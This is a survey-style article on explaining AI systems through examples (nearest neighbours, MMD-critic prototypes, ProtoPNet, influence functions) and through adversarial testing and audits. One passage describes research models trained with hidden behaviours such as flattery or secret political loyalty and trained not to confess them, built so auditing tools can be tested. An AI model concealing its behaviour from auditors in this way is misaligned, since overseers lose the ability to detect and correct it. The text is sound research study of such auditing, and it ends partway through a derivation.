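# Explaining AI systems through examples and adversarial testing

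## What these methods try to explain, and the terms they need

People can explain an AI system without describing its inner workings. In example-based explanation, they use data points to answer a question about the system. These can be cases similar to the one in question, cases the system learned from, or altered cases that it would have decided differently. In adversarial testing, they search for inputs on which the system fails and then look for what those inputs have in common. Example-based explanation developed in the field of explainable AI, and adversarial testing developed largely in computer security. Researchers now apply both to many kinds of systems, including credit scoring and chatbots.

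A bank's model refuses an application for a $70,000 loan, and the applicant asks why. There are at least four honest replies. The bank can show her the file of another applicant with a similar income and credit record whom the model also refused. It can show her an old loan that was never repaid, and explain that the model would have learned to approve her if that loan had not been in its training data. It can tell her that the model would have approved a loan of $68,000. Or someone can test the model on thousands of invented applications and find that it wrongly refuses people who, like her, work for two employers.

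All four replies consist of cases rather than rules or formulas, but they have quite different uses. She can ask for $2,000 less, dispute the old record, or complain on behalf of everyone with two jobs. The similar file gives her nothing to act on, though it may persuade her that the bank treats people alike.

### The model and how it learns

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The bank's model takes the amount requested, the income, the credit score and other fields, and returns "approve" or "refuse". *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), writes the model as *h*, its input as *x* and its output as *h*(*x*). The output also depends on adjustable numbers inside the model, called parameters, which the survey writes together as *θ*. A simple loan model might have one parameter for the weight of income and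 another for the weight of the amount requested. A large language model, which takes in text and returns text, has billions of parameters.

Nobody sets these numbers by hand. The bank supplies training data: past applications, each an input *x* paired with the right answer *y*, here whether the borrower repaid. A loss function ℓ(*x*, *y*, *θ*) turns the model's error on one such pair into a number, large if the model confidently expected repayment and the borrower defaulted, close to zero if it was right. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all *n* training cases as small as possible:

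L(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *θ*)

To find parameters that give a low loss, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter grew slightly. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The gradient can also be computed for the input, with the parameters held fixed. It then shows which small change to an application would change the answer most, which is useful to anyone trying to make the model fail.

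The formula also helps explain how another borrower's past default can affect the decision on a new applicant. Every training case adds one term to the sum. Removing a term shifts the best parameters, usually very slightly but occasionally enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

Each possible application can be plotted as a point on a chart, with the amount on one axis and the credit score on the other. The model approves applications in one region and refuses those in another, and the line between the regions is the decision boundary. With hundreds of fields, the boundary becomes a surface that nobody can draw, and it need not be smooth or simple. A straight path between two cases may cross it several times, as Poché and colleagues warn, so a pair of cases on opposite sides shows only roughly where it runs.

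A neural network computes its answer in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The network's internal representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in these layers and that carries information about it. Two applications that look very different can produce nearly the same internal representation.

### Who gets to look at what

The explanations an outsider can produce depend on how much of the system they can inspect. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets a person design inputs and study the system's outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights (which make up most of the parameters), the internal activity and the gradients, and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probabilities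 behind an output. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and other material surrounding the model.

The four replies to the loan applicant require different levels of access. Anyone who can query the model often enough can find the $68,000 answer or the trouble with two employers. Finding the similar file requires access to the bank's records. Finding the influential old loan requires the records and, with most methods, the model's gradients too. Banks and AI companies don't usually share that much.

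Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit because there are too many possible inputs to try, the auditor's choice of queries affects the result, and a system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited. These positions are compatible. However, more access does not guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator various tools for uncovering hidden behaviour in language models, and it did best with black-box tools.

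### Four things one may want explained

Someone who asks why an AI system did something may be asking about one output, such as the refusal of a particular application. Similar cases and counterfactuals are meant to answer that kind of question. Poché and colleagues call such explanations local, in contrast to global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general.

The tester with the invented applications was looking for a general pattern of behaviour. In example-based explanation, prototypes are meant to show such patterns, using examples chosen or learned to represent whole groups of cases. Red teaming and behavioural audits are meant to find them through testing.

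Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples led to a model's behaviour. These are called influential training examples, and they can help explain a single output (one old loan changed this decision) or the model as a whole (a hundred old loans determined where its decision boundary lies).

One may also ask how the network computes the behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural from mechanistic interpretability. Behavioural interpretability studies a model through pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability studies the parameters and internal activity that produce the outputs. By their standard it must also make causal claims, which researchers support by switching off or altering a component and checking whether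 the behaviour changes. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez and colleagues do not count training-data attribution as mechanistic, because it traces a behaviour to the data without examining the computation in between. But they note that researchers increasingly combine the two, using internal analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check it.

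A good answer to one of these questions may not answer another. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one through sound features and one through a brittle shortcut. Suppose two banks' models both refuse people with two employers. One model has learned that such incomes fluctuate. The other was trained on data in which the field for a second employer was nearly always blank, so it counts any entry there against the applicant. Tests on ordinary applications may never reveal this difference, which appears when the second bank redesigns its form. Testing can also confirm that a model has a capability, but failing to find one does not establish that it is absent.

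### The formats of example-based explanation

An example-based explanation is one that consists of data points instead of rules, scores or a description of the model's internals. What a given data point conveys depends on how it relates to the model and to the case in question, and Poché and colleagues classify the formats by that relation. Their survey covers only natural examples, meaning real training cases, and leaves out invented ones. It also includes "concepts", parts or properties that several examples share. The other formats are these:

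| Format | What the data point is | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case | The training case closest to the one in question | Another applicant with nearly the same file |
| Prototype | A case that stands for a whole group | A typical refused application |
| Criticism | A case that the chosen prototypes represent badly | A refused applicant with a high income and no debts |
| Influential training example | A training case whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change the output | An old default without which the model would approve |
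| Counterfactual | A nearby alternative input that would have received a different output | The same application for $68,000, approved |
| Semi-factual | A greatly altered input that would still receive the same output | The same application for $10,000, still refused |

Even in the top row, which application is "closest" depends on how one measures distance. If the program compares the raw fields of two applications, the result describes the bank's data more than its model. Many methods therefore compare the model's internal representations instead, or weight each field by how much the model relies on it.

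The two loan amounts in the bottom rows come from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026). They apply to different applicants, since a bank that would lend someone $68,000 would not normally refuse them $10,000. The applicant for whom a $2,000 difference would have changed the decision was narrowly refused. The applicant whom the model would refuse even $10,000 learns that the amount was probably never the main problem, but doesn't learn what the main problem was.

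Poché and colleagues define the counterfactual for an input *x* as the closest *x*′ for which *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), and the semi-factual as the farthest *x*′ for which *h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*). Taken literally, the second definition would select the refused applicant in the files who is farthest from this one, and the two might have nothing in common. So they add that a semi-factual should lie close to the decision boundary, in the direction of the nearest case with the opposite answer. Aryal and Keane get a similar effect by changing ideally just one field and keeping the rest close to the original.

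The formats also have opposite effects on people's beliefs about causes. Aryal and Keane's earlier survey, *Even if Explanations* (2023), describes an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. Readers judged his choice of dessert to be more of a cause when they were told that a different dessert would have spared him, and less of one when they were told that a different dessert would also have caused the reaction.

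Aryal and Keane's newer method tries to explain why the decision in a semi-factual stays the same. In their example, an applicant with a middling credit score gets a $20,000 loan and would still get it at $65,000. As the loan amount rises, it contributes less towards approval and the credit score contributes more, even though the score itself hasn't changed. Their program reports both changes to show the applicant what keeps the decision the same. They checked roughly 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from eight existing methods, and 89 per cent showed this pattern of one feature's contribution falling as another's rises.

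Adversarial examples, which belong to the same family, are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. Poché and colleagues describe them with the same formula as counterfactuals, but without the restriction to real cases. They distinguish the two by purpose, since a counterfactual is meant to explain a decision and an adversarial example mainly to test how robust the model is. The formula requires only that the model's answer change, so a person has to judge whether the new answer is a mistake.

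### Red teaming and behavioural audits

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that bring out unwanted behaviour. The term comes from security work, where a "red team" plays the attacker, but it has never had a settled meaning in AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the practice and found significant questions about what it means. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, describes it as emulating real-world attacks on whole systems, not only models. Later that year, *Organization Matters*, a study of red teaming inside organisations, found its boundaries with algorithm auditing and content moderation increasingly blurred.

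A behavioural audit infers what a model tends to do, and under which conditions, from its inputs and outputs. A red team can stop once it finds a single absurd refusal, but an auditor needs to know how often such refusals happen, to whom, and whether the model treats people with one employer better than otherwise identical people with another. Auditors often use examples that red teams have found.

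An auditor who reports that the bank's model penalises second jobs may be mistaken, and with an ordinary model nobody knows the correct answer to check the report against. Researchers therefore train models to have a known behaviour, so that they can score methods for finding it. Such a model is called a model organism. The name comes from biology, and the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the practice to mouse studies, in which a laboratory recreates a disease in order to understand it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, argued for the practice, partly as a way to try out safety techniques on failures known to be present.

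For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to confess when asked. An investigator program questions each model and makes ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. A stricter test uses Pando, a set of models that each follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. According to *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), the investigator has to work out the rule and is scored on how well it predicts the model's answers on inputs the investigator has not seen.

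These planted behaviours may not be realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to put the same harmless quirks into small language models, and matched how strongly the quirks showed. The success of tools that read internal activity still varied widely between training methods. Wang and colleagues ask makers of model organisms to check that the behaviour took hold, that the model kept its general abilities, and that its text and internal activity look natural. Some of the original Pando models fall well short of this standard. When asked to explain a decision, they give no reasons, because they were trained to answer only "yes" or "no". Failing to learn anything by questioning such a model is therefore weak evidence about questioning in general.

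### Explaining and illustrating

An applicant who is shown two refused applications side by side will look for the resemblance herself, and she may find the wrong one. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects, where a person thinks the colour matters but the model uses the shape. They also cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. That is a good reason to be careful, since an example can convince someone of the wrong thing.

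Found failures have the same weakness. If a model wrongly refuses one applicant who has two employers, that shows only how it treated her, and her postcode might have caused the refusal. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation must contain, so their accounts differ on when an example or a found failure explains what a model does and when it only illustrates it. A modest test is held-out prediction, which checks whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs on inputs that played no part in forming it. If the applicant has understood her refusal, she should be able to predict what the model will do with her neighbour, who has two employers and wants $30,000.

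## Representative examples and networks that decide by comparison

To show a refused applicant a similar application, the bank needs a way to measure how similar two applications are. The standard retrieval method, k-nearest neighbours, measures the distance from her application to every application in the training data and returns the *k* closest, where *k* is a small number such as three.

### Distance between inputs and distance inside the network

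The simplest choice is the straight-line distance between the inputs themselves:

distance between inputs = ‖*x* − *x*′‖ = √( Σⱼ (*xⱼ* − *x*′*ⱼ*)² )

Here *xⱼ* is the value in field *j*. The program squares the difference in each field, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Suppose the applicant has a credit score of 650 and asked for $70,000. One earlier applicant had the same score and asked for $71,000, which puts them at a distance of 1,000. Another had a score of 480 and asked for $69,900, at a distance of about 197. The program returns the second, despite the much worse score, because the formula gives a dollar the same weight as a point of credit score. The bank can rescale the fields to prevent this, but then the result depends on the scale it picks.

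This formula does not include the model *h*. If the bank replaced its model, the program would still return the same files, even if the new model led to quite different decisions on them.

Poché and colleagues describe a remedy by Caruana and colleagues, who measured distance in the network's last hidden layer, the last list of numbers before the output. Writing that list as *h*₋₁(*x*), the formula becomes:

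distance in the last hidden layer = ‖*h*₋₁(*x*) − *h*₋₁(*x*′)‖

This distance, measured in the last hidden layer, depends on the model. In many networks the output score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer plus a constant, **w** · *h*₋₁(*x*) + *b*, so the scores of two inputs cannot differ by more than ‖**w**‖ times their distance in the layer. If ‖**w**‖ is 2 and two applications lie 0.1 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.2. The model therefore gives very close neighbours in this layer almost identical scores. Closeness between the inputs themselves gives no comparable assurance, since a change of $2,000 in the amount can be enough to reverse a decision.

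The bound works in only one direction, because two applications can receive the same score and still lie far apart in the layer. It also doesn't explain why two applications are close together. By its last layer, a network may have placed people with two employers right next to people with a recent default simply because it rejects both. An applicant who sees such a neighbour learns that the model treats the two of them alike, but she may not understand why.

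Methods that weight the original fields instead can use the same weights for every case or vary them from case to case. Kenny and Keane's method, COLE, calculates how much each field contributed to the model's output in every case, then looks for the cases with the most similar contributions. Two people refused because of their debts would then be neighbours even if they had asked for very different amounts. The method's weakness is that researchers dispute whether contribution scores reflect what a network does. Poché and colleagues found no agreement on which of these distances is best.

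All of them share some practical problems. A naive search compares the new case with every training case, which is slow for a large data set, although faster search methods exist. Where data are sparse, the nearest case may be very different from the new one. Unless the program checks, it may also return a neighbour who received the opposite decision, which would be a confusing explanation for someone who wants to know why she was refused.

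### Choosing examples to represent a whole data set

A retrieved neighbour helps explain a single decision. Someone who wants an overview of 100,000 applications needs a few prototypes that represent them all. One way to find prototypes is k-medoids, a clustering method whose cluster centres are real data points. Another is ProtoSelect, which draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and looks for a small set of balls that covers most cases of a class and few cases from other classes.

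Methods like these find typical examples. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued that typical examples alone give people too simple a picture, and that people also need criticisms. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both prototypes and criticisms. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) describes prototypes as the majorities in the data and criticisms as the minorities.

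MMD-critic needs a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that gives the similarity of two data points. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let the data be *x*₁ to *xₙ* and the chosen prototypes *z*₁ to *zₘ*. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², measures how badly the prototypes match the data as a whole:

MMD² = (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) − (2/*mn*) Σ *k*(*zᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

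Each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, so it penalises a selection of near-duplicates. The middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between prototypes and data, which lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes lie where the data are dense. The last term depends only on the data. If every data point were a prototype, the three terms would cancel and MMD² would be zero.

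Trying every possible set of prototypes would take far too long, so the program searches greedily. At each step, it adds the point that lowers MMD² the most given those already chosen, and it stops when it reaches the number the user has set. The documentation for one software version, DEEL's *MMDCritic*, expresses the same goal as maximising the middle term minus the first. Under certain conditions on the kernel, adding a prototype never lowers this quantity, and each further prototype raises it by less than it would have earlier. By a standard mathematical result, greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

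Finding one prototype for the data set {0, 1, 2, 10} is a small enough problem to work by hand. The kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2) measures the similarity between two points. Points one apart have a similarity of 0.607, and points two apart have a similarity of 0.135. The similarity between 10 and any of the other points is zero to many decimal places. The sums below use unrounded values, so some last digits differ slightly from sums of the rounded values.

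| Candidate | Sum of its similarities to 0, 1, 2 and 10 | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.607 + 0.135 + 0 = 1.742 | 1 − 2(1.742)/4 + 0.419 = 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.607 + 1 + 0.607 + 0 = 2.213 | 1 − 2(2.213)/4 + 0.419 = 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.135 + 0.607 + 1 + 0 = 1.742 | 1 − 2(1.742)/4 + 0.419 = 0.548 |
| 10 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.000 | 1 − 2(1.000)/4 + 0.419 = 0.919 |

The 1 at the start of each calculation is the prototype's similarity to itself. The 0.419 is the term for the data alone, which is the four sums added together and divided by 16. The candidate 1 has the lowest discrepancy, so it becomes the prototype.

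To find criticisms, the program computes a witness function, which compares the two distributions at a single point:

witness(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *xᵢ*) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *zⱼ*)

A positive value means that there are more data around *x* than the prototypes suggest, and a negative value means that there are fewer. The program looks for large values of either sign among the points that are not already prototypes. With 1 as the prototype:

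- witness(0) = 1.742/4 − 0.607 = −0.171
- witness(2) = 1.742/4 − 0.607 = −0.171
- witness(10) = 1.000/4 − 0 = 0.250

The criticism is 10. If the user asks for several criticisms, the program adds a term that rewards variety, so that they do not all come from the same part of the data. That term makes no difference here because there is only one criticism.

The result agrees with common sense, but it depends on the number of prototypes and the width of the kernel, both of which the user has to choose. If the user asks for two prototypes, the program adds 10 as the second, because the pair {1, 10} brings MMD² down to 0.115, while {1, 0} or {1, 2} only reaches 0.233. The number 10 now counts as typical, and 0 and 2 tie as the criticism. Replacing the 2 in the exponent with 200 makes the kernel ten times as wide, so that even 2 and 10 have a similarity of 0.726. If the user then asks for a single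 prototype, the program picks 2, and its criticism is 0, so the explanation leaves out 10, the most obvious outlier in the data. The method provides no way to tell which width is right, and a problem that a person can see with four numbers would be hidden in 100,000 loan files.

Gurumoorthy et al. (2017), in *ProtoDash*, addressed part of this by weighting each prototype by importance. Criticisms are then the prototypes with the lowest weights, so one procedure produces both. The method also accepts a wider range of kernels. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still list ProtoDash as a representative method in their survey of whether explanations treat groups equally.

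### A network that compares parts of images

A program can also use the prototypes it has chosen to classify new cases. It finds the prototype most similar to the new case and copies its label, and that prototype also serves as the explanation. This works badly on photographs if the program compares raw pixels, because two pictures of the same bird in different poses have very little in common pixel by pixel.

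*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, a neural network that learns its own way of comparing pictures. It compares parts of a picture instead of the whole, and is modelled on how a birdwatcher might justify an identification by pointing to the head and the wing bars.

For bird photographs, the network computes its answer in four steps.

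1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, which is the network's internal representation of one patch of the picture.
2. The network has ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a cell, so the network can measure the distance *d* between any prototype and any cell. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny positive number.
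3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score among the 49 cells. This number says how strongly that part appears somewhere in the picture.
4. A final linear layer multiplies each of these scores by a weight and adds the results up to get a total for each species. A standard formula turns the totals into probabilities.

The similarity score falls as *d* grows. When *d* is large, the fraction in the formula is close to 1, so its logarithm is close to 0. When *d* is 0, the fraction is 1/ε, which is very large; ε is there only to prevent division by zero. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If the logarithm is natural, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

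A person who wants to know why the network classified a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker can check how closely parts of the bird matched the network's prototypes for that species. In the published example, the bird's head scores 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical woodpecker head, and its wing scores 4.392 for similarity to a prototypical wing. If both scores have a weight of 1, together they add 10.891 to the species' total. The program can also display the scores as a heat map over the photograph and draw a box around the best-matching area.

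In the first of three training stages, the program adjusts the image network and the prototypes together. The loss includes the usual penalty for wrong answers, a term that pulls at least one patch of each training picture towards a prototype of the picture's species, and a term that pushes all its patches away from prototypes of other species. The final-layer weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between it and every other species.

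The second stage, called projection, makes the prototypes visible. Until then, a prototype is only a list of numbers that need not correspond to any picture. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch representation from the training pictures of the same species, so the prototype can be shown as part of a real photograph, such as a wing. An earlier network by some of the same researchers used a second network to draw its prototypes, but the drawings were unrealistic when the training pictures were natural photographs.

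Moving the prototypes could make the classifier less accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the moves are small enough and some other conditions hold, a correct answer stays correct as long as the winning species leads the runner-up by at least 2*m*′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here *m*′ is the number of prototypes per species and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far they may move. The product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2, so with ten prototypes per species the lead has to be more than 13.8 points, which is large. The theorem doesn't cover closer decisions, where people most want an explanation. It also assumes that the weights between a prototype and other species are 0, whereas training starts them at −0.5.

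In the third stage, the program retrains only the final layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on arguments of the form "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow".

They tested the network on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and on Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car. These are the percentages of cropped bird photographs that it classified correctly, compared with the same image networks without prototypes:

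| Underlying image network | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

This was a good result at a time when many researchers assumed that an interpretable network would have to be much less accurate. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and the two VGG networks gained slightly. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent on cropped birds. A similar trio reached 91.4 per cent on cars, compared with 92.8 per cent for the best competing system that Chen and colleagues cite. However, a trio has thirty prototypes per species, or 6,000 for the birds, so each answer depends on three times as many comparisons, although each one is as easy to look at as before.

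Chen and colleagues also looked at which patches lay closest to each prototype. These mostly showed the same part of the same species, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. When the nearest patches came from a mixture of species, the prototype usually represented background, and the program could remove it automatically. This check is useful, but it uses ordinary photographs, where patches that the network scores as similar are likely to look similar to people too.

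### When the network's resemblance is not ours

A ProtoPNet explains a decision with two pictures and a number, and the reader has to work out what the pictures share. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that this works only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and devised two experiments, one to challenge each direction of that condition.

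In the first experiment, the researchers tried to make the network match a prototype to an obviously wrong part of the image. They started with a correctly classified photograph in which, for example, a prototypical head matched the bird's head. A program then followed the gradient for the input in 40 small steps to find faint noise that would raise the prototype's similarity to another patch, such as the stomach, and lower its similarity to the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people do not notice. The researchers were not trying to make the network misclassify the bird, and in the published examples it still classified the species correctly. But it now gave a high similarity score between the prototypical head and the stomach.

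Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this worked by trying to move the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 network and on 93.0 per cent with a ResNet-34. They counted a photograph as a success if any one of the five prototypes moved, so the share of individual prototypes that could be moved may be lower.

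Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than the first, which used carefully computed noise. They saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint marks that people barely see. Something like this can easily happen when a data set combines pictures from several sources. They trained new networks on this mixture and compared the networks' responses to compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test picture.

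In their examples, the similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply when the compression was removed. Different prototypes also ranked highest, so the network gave a different explanation for what looks to a person like the same picture. These comparisons cover only a few pictures, but accuracy also fell over the whole test set. With the ResNet-18 network, it fell from 80.2 per cent, when the same half of the species was compressed as in training, to 44.8 per cent when none was. The pictures of the other species were identical in both tests, so the entire fall must come from the species that had been compressed in training. If the two halves contain about the same number of pictures, accuracy on that half fell by roughly 70 percentage points.

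The network had learned to use the compression marks to tell species apart, but its explanations didn't reveal this. They showed one bird's head beside another, so a person would naturally suppose that the heads mattered. With birds, at least, an odd match is easy to spot. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical scans, where a doctor might study the network's prototypes to learn something new about a disease and could mistake an artifact of the scanner for a feature of the disease.

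In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) require an explanation to have fidelity, meaning that it describes the model correctly, and interpretability, meaning that a person can understand it. They say a model that is interpretable by construction has fidelity automatically, since the model is its own explanation. ProtoPNet's scores have that kind of fidelity, because the network adds them up to reach its answer. But Markus and colleagues also ask that an interpretable explanation give similar reasons for similar cases, and the compression experiment shows that ProtoPNet fails to do so. The failure lies in an earlier step, where an ordinary image network turns a patch of the picture into a list of numbers. Nothing makes that step understandable, and the scores cover only what comes after it.

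### Repairs and successors

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a remedy for each of their experiments. Against the noise they used adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the pictures to mislead the network and trains it on the altered versions. This reduced the share of photographs on which they could move a match from 99.5 to 34.0 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 93.0 to 27.0 per cent for ResNet-34. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for ResNet-34. Few people would accept such a loss of accuracy in exchange for explanations that are harder to tamper with.

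Correcting for compression took much less effort. During training, every picture had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, whatever its species, so compression marks no longer indicated the species. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly.

| Underlying image network | Half the species compressed in training: same species compressed at test | Half the species compressed in training: none compressed at test | Random compression in training: same species compressed at test | Random compression in training: none compressed at test |
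|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

With random compression, the collapse disappeared, and the similarity scores became much steadier, though not perfectly steady, in the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues plotted. They say both remedies reduce accuracy, but for this one the size of the reduction depends on the comparison. The scores of 80 to 82 per cent were probably inflated, since the networks could use the compression marks to rule out half of the species. Networks that never saw a compressed picture got 75.8, 79.6 and 76.4 per cent on ordinary photographs. Compared with those scores, random compression lowered ResNet-34's accuracy by about two points and barely affected the other two networks. Somebody has to know about the compression beforehand to use this remedy, and a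 hospital that has never noticed a difference between its scanners will not think of removing it.

Another repair adds to the explanation without changing the network. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Nauta and colleagues proposed a way to find which property makes a patch resemble a prototype. As Poché and colleagues describe it, the program changes one characteristic of the picture, such as its hue or the shapes in it, and measures how much the similarity score changes. If the score hardly changes when a red bird turns green but drops when its outline changes, the match depended on shape. The person no longer has to guess what the two pictures share. But the program can test only the characteristics on its list, and a list of visual properties that people have names for may well not include compression marks.

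Other successors reorganise the comparisons. ProtoTree places prototypes at the branching points of a decision tree, where similarity scores help decide which branch a picture takes. A person can then follow a single path instead of weighing hundreds of scores. HPNet also arranges its prototypes in a hierarchy, and ProSeNet applies the idea to sequences such as time series. These changes shorten explanations or extend them to new kinds of data, but they don't by themselves answer Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism, because ProtoTree uses ProtoPNet's kind of prototype and still measures similarity between internal representations. If those similarities are misleading, presenting them in a tree is arguably worse than presenting them in a long list, because more people would read the tree.

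### Examples of the data and examples the model uses

Despite these faults, ProtoPNet's prototypes depend on the model, unlike MMD-critic's. If the bank runs MMD-critic on the fields of its old applications, it gets the same prototypes and criticisms whether its model is fair, biased or not yet trained, because the calculation uses only the applications and the kernel. A criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly, and the bank's model may handle it well. This is easy to forget, and one of the reviews that NIPS published in 2016, when it accepted Kim and colleagues' paper, summarises the method as a way of identifying where a model performs badly.

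After MMD-critic has selected the cases, the bank can run its model on them. If the model refuses a criticism with a high income and no debts, the bank has learned something about the model. Used this way, MMD-critic is a good way to choose test cases, and the model's outputs supply the evidence. The bank can also run MMD-critic on the model's internal representations instead of the raw fields, an option that DEEL's software provides. The prototypes then depend on the model, since a network that represents everybody with two employers similarly will yield different prototypes from one that distinguishes between them. However, the prototypes are still a summary made from outside the model.

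Chen and colleagues object to taking an ordinary image network, finding the patches that most excite one of its units, and treating those patches as its prototypes. Such prototypes "do not participate in the actual model computation", so explanations built on them may not match how the network reached its answer. Deleting a prototype shows whether the model uses it. If the bank deletes a typical refused application from the list that MMD-critic produced, its model's decisions don't change. Deleting the woodpecker head from Chen and colleagues' network, however, lowers the woodpecker score of the bird in their example by 6.499 times the prototype's weight, and the network may well classify the bird as something else.

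## Training examples that shaped an answer

People can also find out what an ordinary model, which has no list of prototypes to delete from, would have output without a particular training example. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example from the training data, training a new model on the rest and comparing the two models' outputs. The difference is the example's leave-one-out effect. To find out which of 100,000 old loans contributed most to the applicant's refusal, the bank would have to train 100,000 new models.

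In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the effect from the finished model instead. The influence function comes from robust statistics, where it measures how far a single data point moves an estimate.

### From removal to a formula

Let *z* be one training example, input and right answer together, and let *θ̂* be the parameters that training arrived at. Koh and Liang add a small extra weight *ε* to the example:

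*θ*(*ε*) = the parameters that minimise L(*θ*) + *ε* ℓ(*z*, *θ*)

Setting *ε* to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1/*n* removes the example, because the extra term then cancels the example's own term in the average loss. The influence function gives the rate at which the parameters change with *ε* at *ε* = 0, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from 0 to −1/*n*.

At a minimum the gradient, written ∇, is zero:

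∇L(*θ*(*ε*)) + *ε* ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*(*ε*)) = 0

As *ε* changes, the parameters have to move to keep this sum at zero. How far they move depends on the Hessian, *H*, a square table that lists how fast each entry of the gradient of L changes as each parameter grows. It describes the curvature of the training loss. Differentiating the equation at *ε* = 0 gives:

*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ̂*) = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ̂*)

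Multiplying by −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removal:

change in the parameters ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ̂*)

To get the effect on one new case *z*′, such as the applicant's, one multiplies by the gradient of the loss on that case:

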